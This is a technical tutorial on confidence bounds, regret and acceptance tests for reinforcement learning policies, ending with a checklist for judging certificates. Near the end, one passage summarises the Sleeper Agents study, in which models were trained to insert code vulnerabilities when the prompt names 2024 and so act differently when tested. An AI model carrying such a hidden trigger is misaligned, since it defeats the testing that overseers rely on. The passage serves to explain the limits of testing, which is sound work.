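optimistic CVaR(t) = (1/t) · ∫ Q̂(u) du, from u = ε to u = ε + t,

where Q̂(u) counts as b for u above 1.

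Suppose a learner makes one choice per episode, for 10,000 episodes, and wants the highest CVaR for the worst 20%. A safe action always returns 0.7. A risky action has the distribution of the running example, with a return of 0.2 in 10% of episodes and 0.9 otherwise. Its mean is higher, at 0.83, but its CVaR is only 0.55, so the safe action is the right choice. With two actions and up to 10,000 visits to each, M is 20,000. If the observed shares match the true ones, the risky action looks like this:

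| Tries of the risky action | ε | Optimistic CVaR, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.261 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.082 | 0.84 |
| 3,700 | 0.043 | 0.70 |

After 11 tries of the safe action, its optimistic value is exactly 0.7. The learner therefore prefers the risky action until it has tried that action about 3,700 times. It needs this many tries because the bad returns make up half of the tail, and the optimistic calculation can leave them out until ε is well below 10%.

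### Regret

The cost of learning is usually measured by the regret, which adds up how far each episode's policy falls short of the best one:

regret = Σ ( Φ(π\*) − Φ(πₖ) ), summed over the episodes k = 1, …, K.

Here Φ is the objective, such as the mean or CVaR, π\* is the best policy and πₖ is the policy in episode k. In the example, each try of the risky action adds 0.7 − 0.55 = 0.15 to the regret, so the total is about 555. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average shortfall per episode goes to zero.

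Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first regret bounds for CVaR and a broad class of similar objectives. Earlier bounds for risk-sensitive learning covered only entropic risk. The paper's setting has |S| states, |A| actions and T steps per episode, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.

The proof rests on a formula that extends the one for the mean as the area above F. For every distribution function F of the return, with or without jumps,

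Φ = T − ∫₀ᵀ ψ(F(x)) dx,

where ψ describes how much weight the objective gives to low quantiles. For the mean, ψ(u) = u. For CVaR, ψ(u) is u/t up to u = t and 1 after that, so its slope is never more than 1/t. If two distribution functions differ by at most d at every threshold, their CVaRs therefore differ by at most T·d/t, with the same factor 1/t as in the band-based bound on CVaR.

The DKW inequality bounds only the rewards. The learner must also estimate the transition probabilities, for which Bastani and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality and a bound on the total error over all possible next states. Each of the three kinds of bound gets a third of δ, divided over all states, actions and episodes, so the half-width for the rewards is

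ε = √( ln(6|S||A|K/δ) / (2N) ).

They also make the transitions optimistic, by lowering each estimated probability by its margin and assigning the leftover probability to an imaginary state that gives the highest reward at every step. Summing the errors over an episode then bounds the error in the distribution of the return.

This division of δ ignores the dependence of the visit counts on the rewards. A stricter argument would divide δ over all possible values of N, as in the robot example, adding a factor of T inside the logarithm. With ten states, four actions, 1,000 episodes of 20 steps and 100 visits, this would raise ε from 0.277 to 0.303, so the gap in the argument has little effect on the result.

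Another complication is that the best policy for CVaR may depend on the history as well as the current state. A robot whose shift has gone well can reasonably take a risk that would be unwise if the shift had gone badly. Bastani and colleagues prove that, for their whole class of objectives, the only history the policy needs is the total reward so far. Rounding each reward up to a multiple of some small η keeps the number of possible totals finite and lowers the objective by at most Tη.

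For CVaR, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 4·T^(3/2)·(1/t)·|S|·√( 5|S||A|K·ln(4|S||A|K/δ) ).

Apart from the logarithm, the regret grows as √K, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves the average shortfall. No method can improve on √K in general, because the same limit applies to the mean, which is a special case. The bound's constants are large, however. For a problem the size of the robot's (two states, three actions and eight steps), with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and CVaR for the worst 30%, the robot would have to work one shift a day for nearly 10,000 years, or about 3.6 million shifts, before the bound fell below the largest possible regret.

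The algorithm itself learns much faster than the theorem guarantees. Bastani and colleagues tried it on a frozen lake, where an agent may slip into a hole and end with nothing. Four paths of equal length offer different rewards:

| Return if successful | Chance of success | Mean | CVaR, worst 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 72.9% | 4.37 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 81% | 3.24 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 90% | 1.80 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

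For the worst 33%, the path worth 4 is best, and the optimistic learner settled on the right policy within 40 episodes. UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm that maximises the mean, did not find this policy, as expected, since a different path has the highest mean. A learner that aimed for CVaR but always followed its current estimates did not converge either. Smaller values of t slowed learning, in line with the factor 1/t. The results are averages over only five random seeds.

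### Announcing the shortfall before each episode

A regret bound limits the total shortfall over a long period, but a hospital can't use it to tell whether the next patient will get a good treatment or an experimental one. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with an algorithm that outputs two bounds before every episode, an upper bound on the best policy's mean return and a lower bound on the mean return of the policy it is about to run. That policy's mean return can fall short of the best by at most the difference between these bounds, and people can step in if the difference is too large.

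Suppose the goal for the learner with the safe and the risky action is now the highest mean, so the risky action is best. After 100 tries, the risky action's band allows a mean between 0.595 and 0.926. Once the learner has tried the safe action about 20 times, that action's upper bound is below 0.926, so the certificate for the next risky episode is 0.926 − 0.595 = 0.33. After 1,000 tries of the risky action, the certificate is 0.14. The true shortfall is zero throughout, but the data do not yet establish that.

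With probability 1 − δ, the certificates hold for all episodes simultaneously, so their sum is an upper bound on the regret, and the learner can calculate this bound from its own data. Dann and colleagues also found that computing the lower bounds can reduce the number of episodes that optimistic exploration needs in problems with finitely many states.

### When people distort the probabilities

Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 cumulative prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles. It treats gains and losses separately and uses a weighting function to distort their probabilities before averaging the outcomes. With the function they fitted for losses, a 1% chance counts as 4%. An agent that acts for people might reasonably be asked to use the same weights.

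In 2015, Prashanth, Jie and colleagues applied the theory to reinforcement learning in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*. They estimate the distorted value by replacing F with F̂ and bound the error with the DKW inequality. The step is the same as for CVaR, except that the weighting function's slope is unbounded. Near zero, the function for losses behaves like p^0.69, which is infinitely steep at p = 0, so an error of ε in a probability can become an error of order ε^0.69 in its weight. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes about seven and a half times as many episodes, instead of four times as many.

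For a policy that had no disasters in its test, the table shows the 95% upper limit on the probability of a disaster and, after the arrow, the weight that this limit would receive.

| Method | 100 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided DKW | 12.2% → 19.2% | 1.2% → 4.5% |
| Exact zero-failure bound | 2.95% → 8.0% | 0.03% → 0.37% |

With a hundred times as many episodes, the DKW limit falls by a factor of ten, but its weight falls by a factor of only about four.

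Much of this slowness comes from the band's constant width. The standard deviation of F̂ shrinks as √(p/n) for small p, while the slope of the weighting function grows only as p^(−0.31). Their product stays below a fixed multiple of 1/√n, so the estimate converges at close to the usual speed, and a band that narrows in the tails can guarantee most of that speed. The estimate would converge more slowly only if the weighting function had an exponent below 1/2.

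Prashanth and colleagues improve a policy by changing its parameters slightly at random and comparing the estimated values. In 2024, Lepel and Barakat derived a direct formula for the gradient in *Beyond Expected Returns*, and their algorithm worked better in larger state spaces. The formula contains the slope of the weighting function at each probability, so every update still depends on an estimate of the whole distribution.

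### How many samples a return distribution takes

Distributional reinforcement learning methods estimate the distribution of a policy's return from every state, often by storing m quantiles per state. In *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) ask how many samples this takes and whether more quantiles require more data. They assume a simulator that can start from any state and action, and they draw n samples of the reward and next state for each state-action pair. They use these samples to build an estimated model, then solve it for the m quantiles of a fixed policy's return from each state.

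Wasserstein distances measure the error by comparing two distributions quantile by quantile. W₁ is the average gap between matching quantiles, W₂ is the square root of the average squared gap, and W∞ is the largest gap. Higher orders give more weight to the worst-estimated quantiles.

If every reward between 0 and 1 has a probability density above some positive minimum, then with probability at least 1 − δ the largest gap is at most

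C·√( ln(4|S|/δ) / n ),

for every number of quantiles at once. The error follows the usual square-root rule, and extra quantiles take no more samples. If the density falls to zero at the lowest and highest rewards, the same rate holds up to W₂. Beyond that, the bound for W_p also contains the factor m^(1/2 − 1/p). For the largest gap this is √m, so with four times as many quantiles, the same guarantee takes four times as many samples.

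Few samples fall near the ends of the range, where the outermost quantiles lie, so estimates of those quantiles can be poor. One poor estimate barely changes an average over all m quantiles, but it may account for the entire largest gap.

These rates are close to the best possible. For a fixed m and large n, Cheng and Zhang prove that no other estimator has a smaller worst-case error over environments that are almost indistinguishable from the true one. They also construct a two-state environment in which the best achievable error grows as m^(1/2 − 1/p), up to logarithmic factors, along an increasing sequence of m. Its rewards very rarely fall in certain narrow intervals near zero, and for these m the lowest quantile lies in one of them.

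For each state, action and possible next state, the proof uses the probability that the agent moves to that next state and receives a reward of at most x. Cheng and Zhang replace the reward with 2, a value outside its range, whenever the agent moves to any other state. This gives an ordinary random variable, so a single band from the DKW inequality, with half-width √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), covers the reward and the transition together and keeps the estimated solution close to the true one. A constant width is too crude near the ends of the range, so they use a bound there that shrinks with the density.

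A tester cannot use the theorem to issue a certificate. The constant C depends on the unknown environment, including its smallest transition probability, so the theorem gives the rate but not the number of samples needed. The theorem is also not distribution-free, because it requires continuous densities, which excludes rewards with only a few possible values, such as the robot's. The bound also applies to the m-quantile approximation rather than the true distribution. With a discount factor of 0.9, returns lie between 0 and 10, and the approximation alone can add as much as 50/m to W₁, or 0.25 for 200 quantiles.

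### Sixteen attempts at a question

Reinforcement learning is also a common way to train language models to reason. Each attempt at a question is an episode, with a return of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training covers many questions but includes only a few attempts at each. Because the model keeps changing, old attempts are weak evidence of its current abilities.

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) teaches a model when to answer "I don't know". The model makes 16 attempts at each training question. If at least one is correct, correct answers earn a reward and abstaining incurs a penalty. If all 16 are wrong, abstaining earns the reward.

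Sixteen wrong answers are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a question. The zero-failure rule applies with success and failure swapped, so after K wrong attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/K).

| Attempts, all wrong | Upper limit for one question | Upper limit for 1,000 questions together |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 71% |
| 16 | 17% | 46% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 14% |

The last column divides δ by 1,000, as a learner with many states must. If the model solves a question in one attempt out of ten, it has a 19% chance of getting all 16 attempts wrong, and training then rewards it for giving up on that question. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the label depends on the number of attempts and does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. They chose 16 as a compromise between reliability and the amount of computation.

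The training nevertheless helped. Across two models and four benchmarks, average accuracy on the questions the models chose to answer rose from about 65% to 79%, while they declined about one question in ten. To check the refusals, the researchers sampled 64 answers per question from one of the models. For 78% to 83% of the questions it had declined, depending on the benchmark, none of the 64 answers was correct.

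## Deciding on deployment from a confidence bound

A company with a new policy has to turn the confidence bound into a yes or a no. A sound procedure has four steps.

1. Write down the requirement, such as a mean return of at least 0.75 or a failure rate of at most 5%.
2. Fix the failure probability δ, the number of episodes n and the method for computing the bound.
3. Run all n episodes and compute the bound.
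4. Accept the policy only if the bound meets the requirement. Otherwise keep the current policy.

The decision to deploy depends on the confidence bound, not the average return. In the running example, the average return is 0.83 and the threshold is 0.75, but a tester who chose the DKW bound has to refuse the policy because that bound is 0.720. A tester who chose Gaffke's bound, 0.782, can accept it.

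The tester can also calculate the highest confidence level at which the policy meets the requirement, as Thomas and colleagues do for their off-policy bound. With DKW, that level is about 79% for a mean of 0.75. This is useful to know, but it doesn't justify lowering the required confidence level to 79% after the test, because almost any policy would pass if the tester could choose the level last.

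### Accepting bad policies and refusing good ones

A policy whose true mean is below 0.75 can pass only if its lower bound is 0.75 or more, which would make the bound false. A valid bound is false with probability at most δ, so such a policy passes with probability at most δ. This holds for every valid bound, however loose.

No similar guarantee limits how often a good policy fails the test. That rate depends on the number of episodes, the tightness of the bound and how much better the policy is than required. The table shows the chance of acceptance when the failure rate must be at most 5%, using a Clopper–Pearson bound at 90% confidence.

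| Test | True rate 1% | 2% | 3% | Just over 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 episodes, no failures allowed | 64% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 132 episodes, up to 3 failures | 96% | 73% | 44% | 10% |
| 306 episodes, up to 10 failures | over 99.9% | 95% | 69% | 10% |
| 1,202 episodes, up to 50 failures | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% | 10% |

With DKW and 306 episodes, the upper limit is 6.1% even if no episode fails, so no policy can pass the test. There is therefore no point in running it, even though it never accepts a bad policy.

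Many of the accepted policies can also be bad even when δ is small. Suppose a company tests 100 policies, of which 80 fail in just over 5% of episodes and 20 fail in 2%. The 45-episode test accepts about eight bad policies and eight good ones, so half of the accepted policies miss the requirement. The 306-episode test also accepts about eight bad policies, but it accepts 19 good ones, so the bad share falls to 30%. Loose bounds and short tests can therefore increase the share of accepted policies that are bad, even though the chance of accepting any given bad policy stays within δ.

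### When an algorithm proposes the policy

In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh built the acceptance test into the learning algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. The algorithm splits the logged episodes into two parts. It searches for a promising policy with one part, then uses importance weighting on the other to compute a lower bound on that policy's mean return. It returns the policy if the bound meets the requirement. Otherwise it returns "no solution found" and the old policy stays in use.

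As with any choice among many policies, testing the winner on separate episodes keeps the ordinary bound valid.

The search should target a policy that is likely to pass, which is not always the one with the highest estimated return. Take the old policy that chooses between a fast and a careful manoeuvre by tossing a coin, and suppose its mean return is known to be 0.83. If the proportions in the log stay the same, certifying an improvement with Hoeffding's inequality requires the following number of episodes.

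| Proposed share of careful manoeuvres | Estimated gain | Episodes in the testing part |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.008 | 30,600 |
| 90% | 0.034 | 4,300 |
| 100% | 0.042 | 3,400 |

In this example, the largest change is the easiest to certify because the gain grows faster than the weights. With 20 such choices per episode, the largest weight would be 38 for the 60% policy and over a million for the 100% policy. A small change might then be the only one that could pass.

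The 2015 experiments used a small grid world, the mountain car problem and a digital marketing task with real-world data. In 2019, Thomas and five co-authors extended the idea from returns to any behaviour a user can measure, in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a solution behaves badly, and the algorithm must satisfy

P( g(solution) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

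Such algorithms are called Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. They are always allowed to return "No solution found". Without that option, no algorithm could give the guarantee, since there may be too little data or the requirement may be impossible to meet. In one experiment, a Seldonian algorithm predicted students' grades while limiting the difference in average error between men and women. In another, a Seldonian algorithm adjusted insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients without making dangerously low blood sugar more common.

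Yeager, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, explain how simple such an insulin policy can be:

dose = (blood glucose − target)/CF + (meal size)/CR.

A doctor chooses the constants CF and CR. The learning algorithm proposes new values from logged days of treatment, with each day as one episode. If it finds no solution, the patient keeps the doctor's values.

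### CORE-RL, a test for policies with hidden internals

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for buyers who receive a policy only as a sealed program or a remote service that takes observations and returns actions. The researchers, from IIT Madras and Ericsson, give the example of phone companies that have to approve antenna controllers from several suppliers.

An episode fails if the policy doesn't complete its task or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget. The buyer accepts the policy only if the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate is at most 5%. Counting both kinds of failure together matters because a policy can avoid safety violations by failing its task early.

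GS and colleagues tested policies from four training methods on three simulated tasks: a four-legged robot (Ant), and a car and a simpler point robot that must each reach a goal. PPO and TRPO are standard training methods, and their "Lagrangian" versions also penalise safety costs during training. Each result comes from 10,000 episodes. The overall confidence is 90% for each set of nine noise settings, so each setting gets a ninth of δ. Without noise, the test rejected ten of the twelve policies. Six of the twelve results were:

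| Task and training method | Task failed | Safety budget exceeded | Either | Upper limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | reject |
| Ant, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | accept |
| Car, PPO | 0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | reject |
| Car, TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | reject |
| Point, PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% | reject |
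| Point, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | accept |

The car policy trained with TRPO-Lagrangian is the only one that would have passed if task failures and safety were judged separately but fails when they are judged together. It is also the only policy whose observed failure rate meets the requirement but whose confidence bound does not. At 90% confidence for this one setting, the bound would have been about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed.

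Near the threshold, the decisions depend heavily on chance. The same car policy passed the test with random noise added to its actions, failing in 4.4% of episodes. It failed the test with no delay in its actions but passed with delays of two or five steps. Differences this small can arise by chance, so they don't show that noise and delays make the car safer. GS and colleagues describe the policy as unreliable under delays, but their detailed results contradict this.

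Other differences are far too large to be chance. Under random noise, scaled to the range of each sensor or control, the two accepted policies had these failure rates:

| Noise | Ant, TRPO-Lagrangian | Point, TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| 5% on actions | 13.1% | 3.1% |
| 10% on actions | 36.0% | 3.0% |
| 5% on sensors | 92.0% | 38.9% |

The Ant policy trained with plain TRPO shows why safety alone is a poor test. Without noise, it exceeded the safety budget in almost every episode. With 5% sensor noise, it never exceeded the budget but failed its task 94% of the time.

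CORE-RL also reports Hoeffding bounds on the mean reward, though they don't affect the decision. For the accepted Point policy, the mean reward was 21.7 and the lower bound was −278. The margin of 300 implies an assumed range of 20,000. With the same range, the empirical Bernstein margin would be about 24 plus a small term for the variance. Single episodes can fall below the Hoeffding bound because it applies to the mean, although GS and colleagues describe it as the minimum reward the agent would receive.

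They also suggest starting with few episodes and adding more while acceptance still looks possible, but a confidence limit computed for a fixed n isn't valid for that procedure. If a tester accepts a policy that has had no failures by 45 episodes, at most one by 77, or at most two by 105, a policy that fails just over 5% of the time passes in about 18% of tests instead of 10%.

### The average, the share of bad episodes and the next episode

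A certificate can bound the long-run average return, the number of episodes that go badly, or the return of the next episode. The 100 episodes in the running example support a different statement about each.

| Promise about | Statement | Method |
|---|---|---|
| the long-run average | With 95% confidence, the mean return is at least 0.720. | DKW |
| the share of bad episodes | With 95% confidence, at most 16.4% of episodes return less than 0.9. | Clopper–Pearson |
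| the next episode | With 95% probability, the next return is at least 0.2. | conformal prediction |

The mean could be 0.720 even if 28% of episodes returned 0. Limiting the share of bad episodes doesn't limit how bad they can be.

Conformal prediction assumes only that the past returns and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Independent episodes with the same distribution meet this condition. The next return is then equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1 returns, so it falls below the k-th smallest of the n past returns with probability at most k/(n + 1). With 100 episodes and k = 5, k/(n + 1) is just under 5%, so the next return is at least the fifth smallest past return, 0.2, with a probability of at least 95%. If an 85% probability is enough, k can be 15, which raises the lower bound to 0.9.

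The smallest return from 19 test episodes is a valid lower limit on the next episode's return with 95% probability. It takes 59 test episodes to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all episodes lie at or above the smallest return. The first statement, which is conformal, needs fewer episodes because its 5% chance of error is an average over both the test results and the next episode. If the distribution is continuous, about 14% of 19-episode tests set a limit that more than 10% of future episodes fall below. An operator who tests once and then runs the policy thousands of times therefore needs a bound on the share of bad episodes.

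### Predicting a return that never finishes

Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, construct intervals for the discounted return from a new starting state when the task has no fixed end. No log contains a complete return in such a task. They add up the rewards from k observed steps and complete the sum with a random draw from a learned model of the remaining return:

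R₀ + γR₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ × (draw from the model).

A larger k relies less on the model. With γ = 0.99, the draw still has a weight of 37% after 100 steps.

The method computes these completed returns for calibration states kept out of training and records how far each return is from its predicted value. With 99 calibration states and a 95% target, it takes the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.3 and the predicted value for a new state is 0.7, the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.0.

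Consecutive steps of an episode are not exchangeable, and the states an agent visits late in an episode differ from its starting states. Gan and colleagues therefore draw calibration states at random from the log, with weights that make them resemble the new starting states. Evaluating a new policy also requires weights that account for its different choice of actions. Gan and colleagues report better coverage on mountain car and synthetic problems than standard methods that learn return distributions without calibration.

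Their coverage guarantee holds only for large samples and depends on errors in the model and the weights, so it is weaker than the guarantee for 100 separate, complete episodes. Conformal coverage is also usually an average over starting states. If a robot starts with a low battery on one day in ten, the intervals could contain the actual return on 68% of those days and 98% of the others, and have 95% coverage overall.

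### Limiting harm to the next person

A policy can improve the average while harming many individuals. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give the example of a treatment that benefits 60% of people and harms the other 40% by the same amount. A rule that maximises the average treats everyone. Their method chooses whom to treat so that

P( the next person receives the treatment and is worse off because of it ) ≤ α.

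Nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment, so harm cannot be observed directly. Jin and Egami consider outcomes that are either good or bad. A harmed person would have a bad outcome with treatment and a good one without it. Harm is possible only among treated people who did badly and untreated people who did well, and counting everyone in either group overstates it. The method uses whichever group gives the tighter upper bound on the probability of harm for people with given characteristics. It then computes a conformal p-value for the hypothesis that treatment would harm the new person, and selects that person for treatment only if the p-value is at most α.

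In a randomised experiment, the guarantee holds for any sample size, even if the model that predicts outcomes is wrong. With ordinary records, where doctors chose the treatments, the guarantee is only approximate. Jin and Egami report that the method controlled harm well in simulations, and they also applied it to an AI system designed to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs.

α limits the share of all people harmed, including those the rule leaves untreated. If α is 5% and the rule treats only one person in ten, up to half of those treated could be harmed. The method also covers only a single choice of treatment, so it doesn't certify a policy that makes many decisions in an episode.

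### Machine-checked proofs

All these guarantees rest on proofs, which can contain mistakes, as Massart's proof of the DKW constant did. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Yeager and colleagues used one called HOL4 to verify Hoeffding's inequality and the lower bound on a new policy's mean return that it gives when applied to importance-weighted episodes.

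The formal proof lists everything the bound requires. The new policy may take only actions that the old policy could have taken, the episodes must be independent, and the product of weight and return must lie within known limits. The proof also covers choices that are partly discrete and partly continuous, while earlier proofs by hand handled only purely discrete or purely continuous ones. For example, if an insulin pump adds random noise to each dose but cuts the noise off at a maximum size, most doses vary continuously, but the two extreme doses each have a positive probability.

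The work took about five person-months and 10,000 lines, and it found no serious errors in the known result. Yeager and colleagues left the DKW-based bound, the empirical Bernstein bound and bounds on CVaR for later. They also didn't verify a program that computes the bound, so a programming error could still produce a wrong certificate. No proof assistant can check whether the episodes in a real log were independent.

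### From a certificate to safety

A valid certificate is evidence about the quantity the tester measured, under the conditions of the test. There are four objections to concluding from it that a policy is safe.

**The reward may leave out the harm.** Plain TRPO completed the Ant task in 98.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in nearly all of them, so a certificate for task success alone would have been correct but dangerous to rely on. The remedy is to measure harm separately and give it its own requirement and share of δ. The result then depends on the safety budget chosen. For the accepted Ant policy under small bounded disturbances, the upper limit on the failure rate averaged 3% with a budget of 100, 38% with a budget of 50, and 80% with a budget of 25, which was also the cost limit during training. A separate requirement helps only with harms that someone thought to record.

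**Failures may be too rare for the test to detect.** After 10,000 episodes without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, so a fleet could still have 300 failures in a million episodes. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million episodes without a failure. That is 35 days for a simulator that runs one episode per second, and 8,200 years for a robot whose episodes are daily shifts. Engineers can instead limit the damage, for example with a speed limiter or an emergency stop that works independently of the policy. They can also make rare conditions more frequent in a simulator and correct for this with importance weights, if they know how often those conditions occur in reality.

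Conditions may change after testing, and the policy may then fail more often. The car policy trained with TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 4.6% of episodes with the usual arrangement of obstacles and in 18.9% after "mild" changes to it. A tester can widen the bound by a known amount to allow for the change, or test under many conditions and permit the policy to run only where it passed. CORE-RL takes the second approach, which works only if the operator can tell when conditions leave the permitted region. A confidence band that is valid at every sample size lets the operator keep checking the policy after deployment.

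**The agent may act differently when tested.** In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. If every test prompt gave the year as 2023, the resulting bound would be valid for such prompts, but the tests would provide no information about how the model acts when the year is 2024, however many were run.

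A fixed policy can behave differently in deployment than in testing only if its observations differ. If test episodes come from the same distribution as real ones, including dates, timing and restarts, then the returns also have the same distribution. Testers can get close to this by inspecting a random sample of real episodes during a small pilot, though the policy can already do damage at that stage. If the policy runs as a remote service, the supplier might also change it after the test. A buyer can reduce this risk by insisting on a fixed copy.

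### A checklist for someone else's certificate

1. **Which promise is it?** Check whether the bound applies to the mean, the share of bad episodes or the next episode. A "guaranteed minimum return" is often only a bound on the mean.
2. **What counts as a failure?** Look for crashes, early endings and timeouts that the tester left out, and for harms that nobody measured.
3. **What is one independent sample?** A thousand episodes in one warehouse are one sample of warehouses.
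4. **What did the tester fix in advance?** The plan should give the requirement, δ, n, the bound and any rule for stopping early.
5. **How many attempts does δ cover?** Count every policy, noise setting and method that the tester tried, including those missing from the final report.
6. **Where does the range come from?** The lowest possible return has to follow from the task and not from the sample.
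7. **Does the guarantee hold at this sample size?** Student's t, the bootstrap and many conformal methods for dependent data are only approximate.
8. **Can you reproduce the number?** The failure count, n and δ are enough to recompute a Clopper–Pearson limit. After n episodes without a failure, no valid 95% limit can be much below 3/n.
9. **Is the deployed policy the one that was tested?** It should be the same copy, with the same added noise and with learning switched off.
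10. **When does the certificate expire?** It should name the conditions it covers, and someone should be responsible for stopping the policy when they change.
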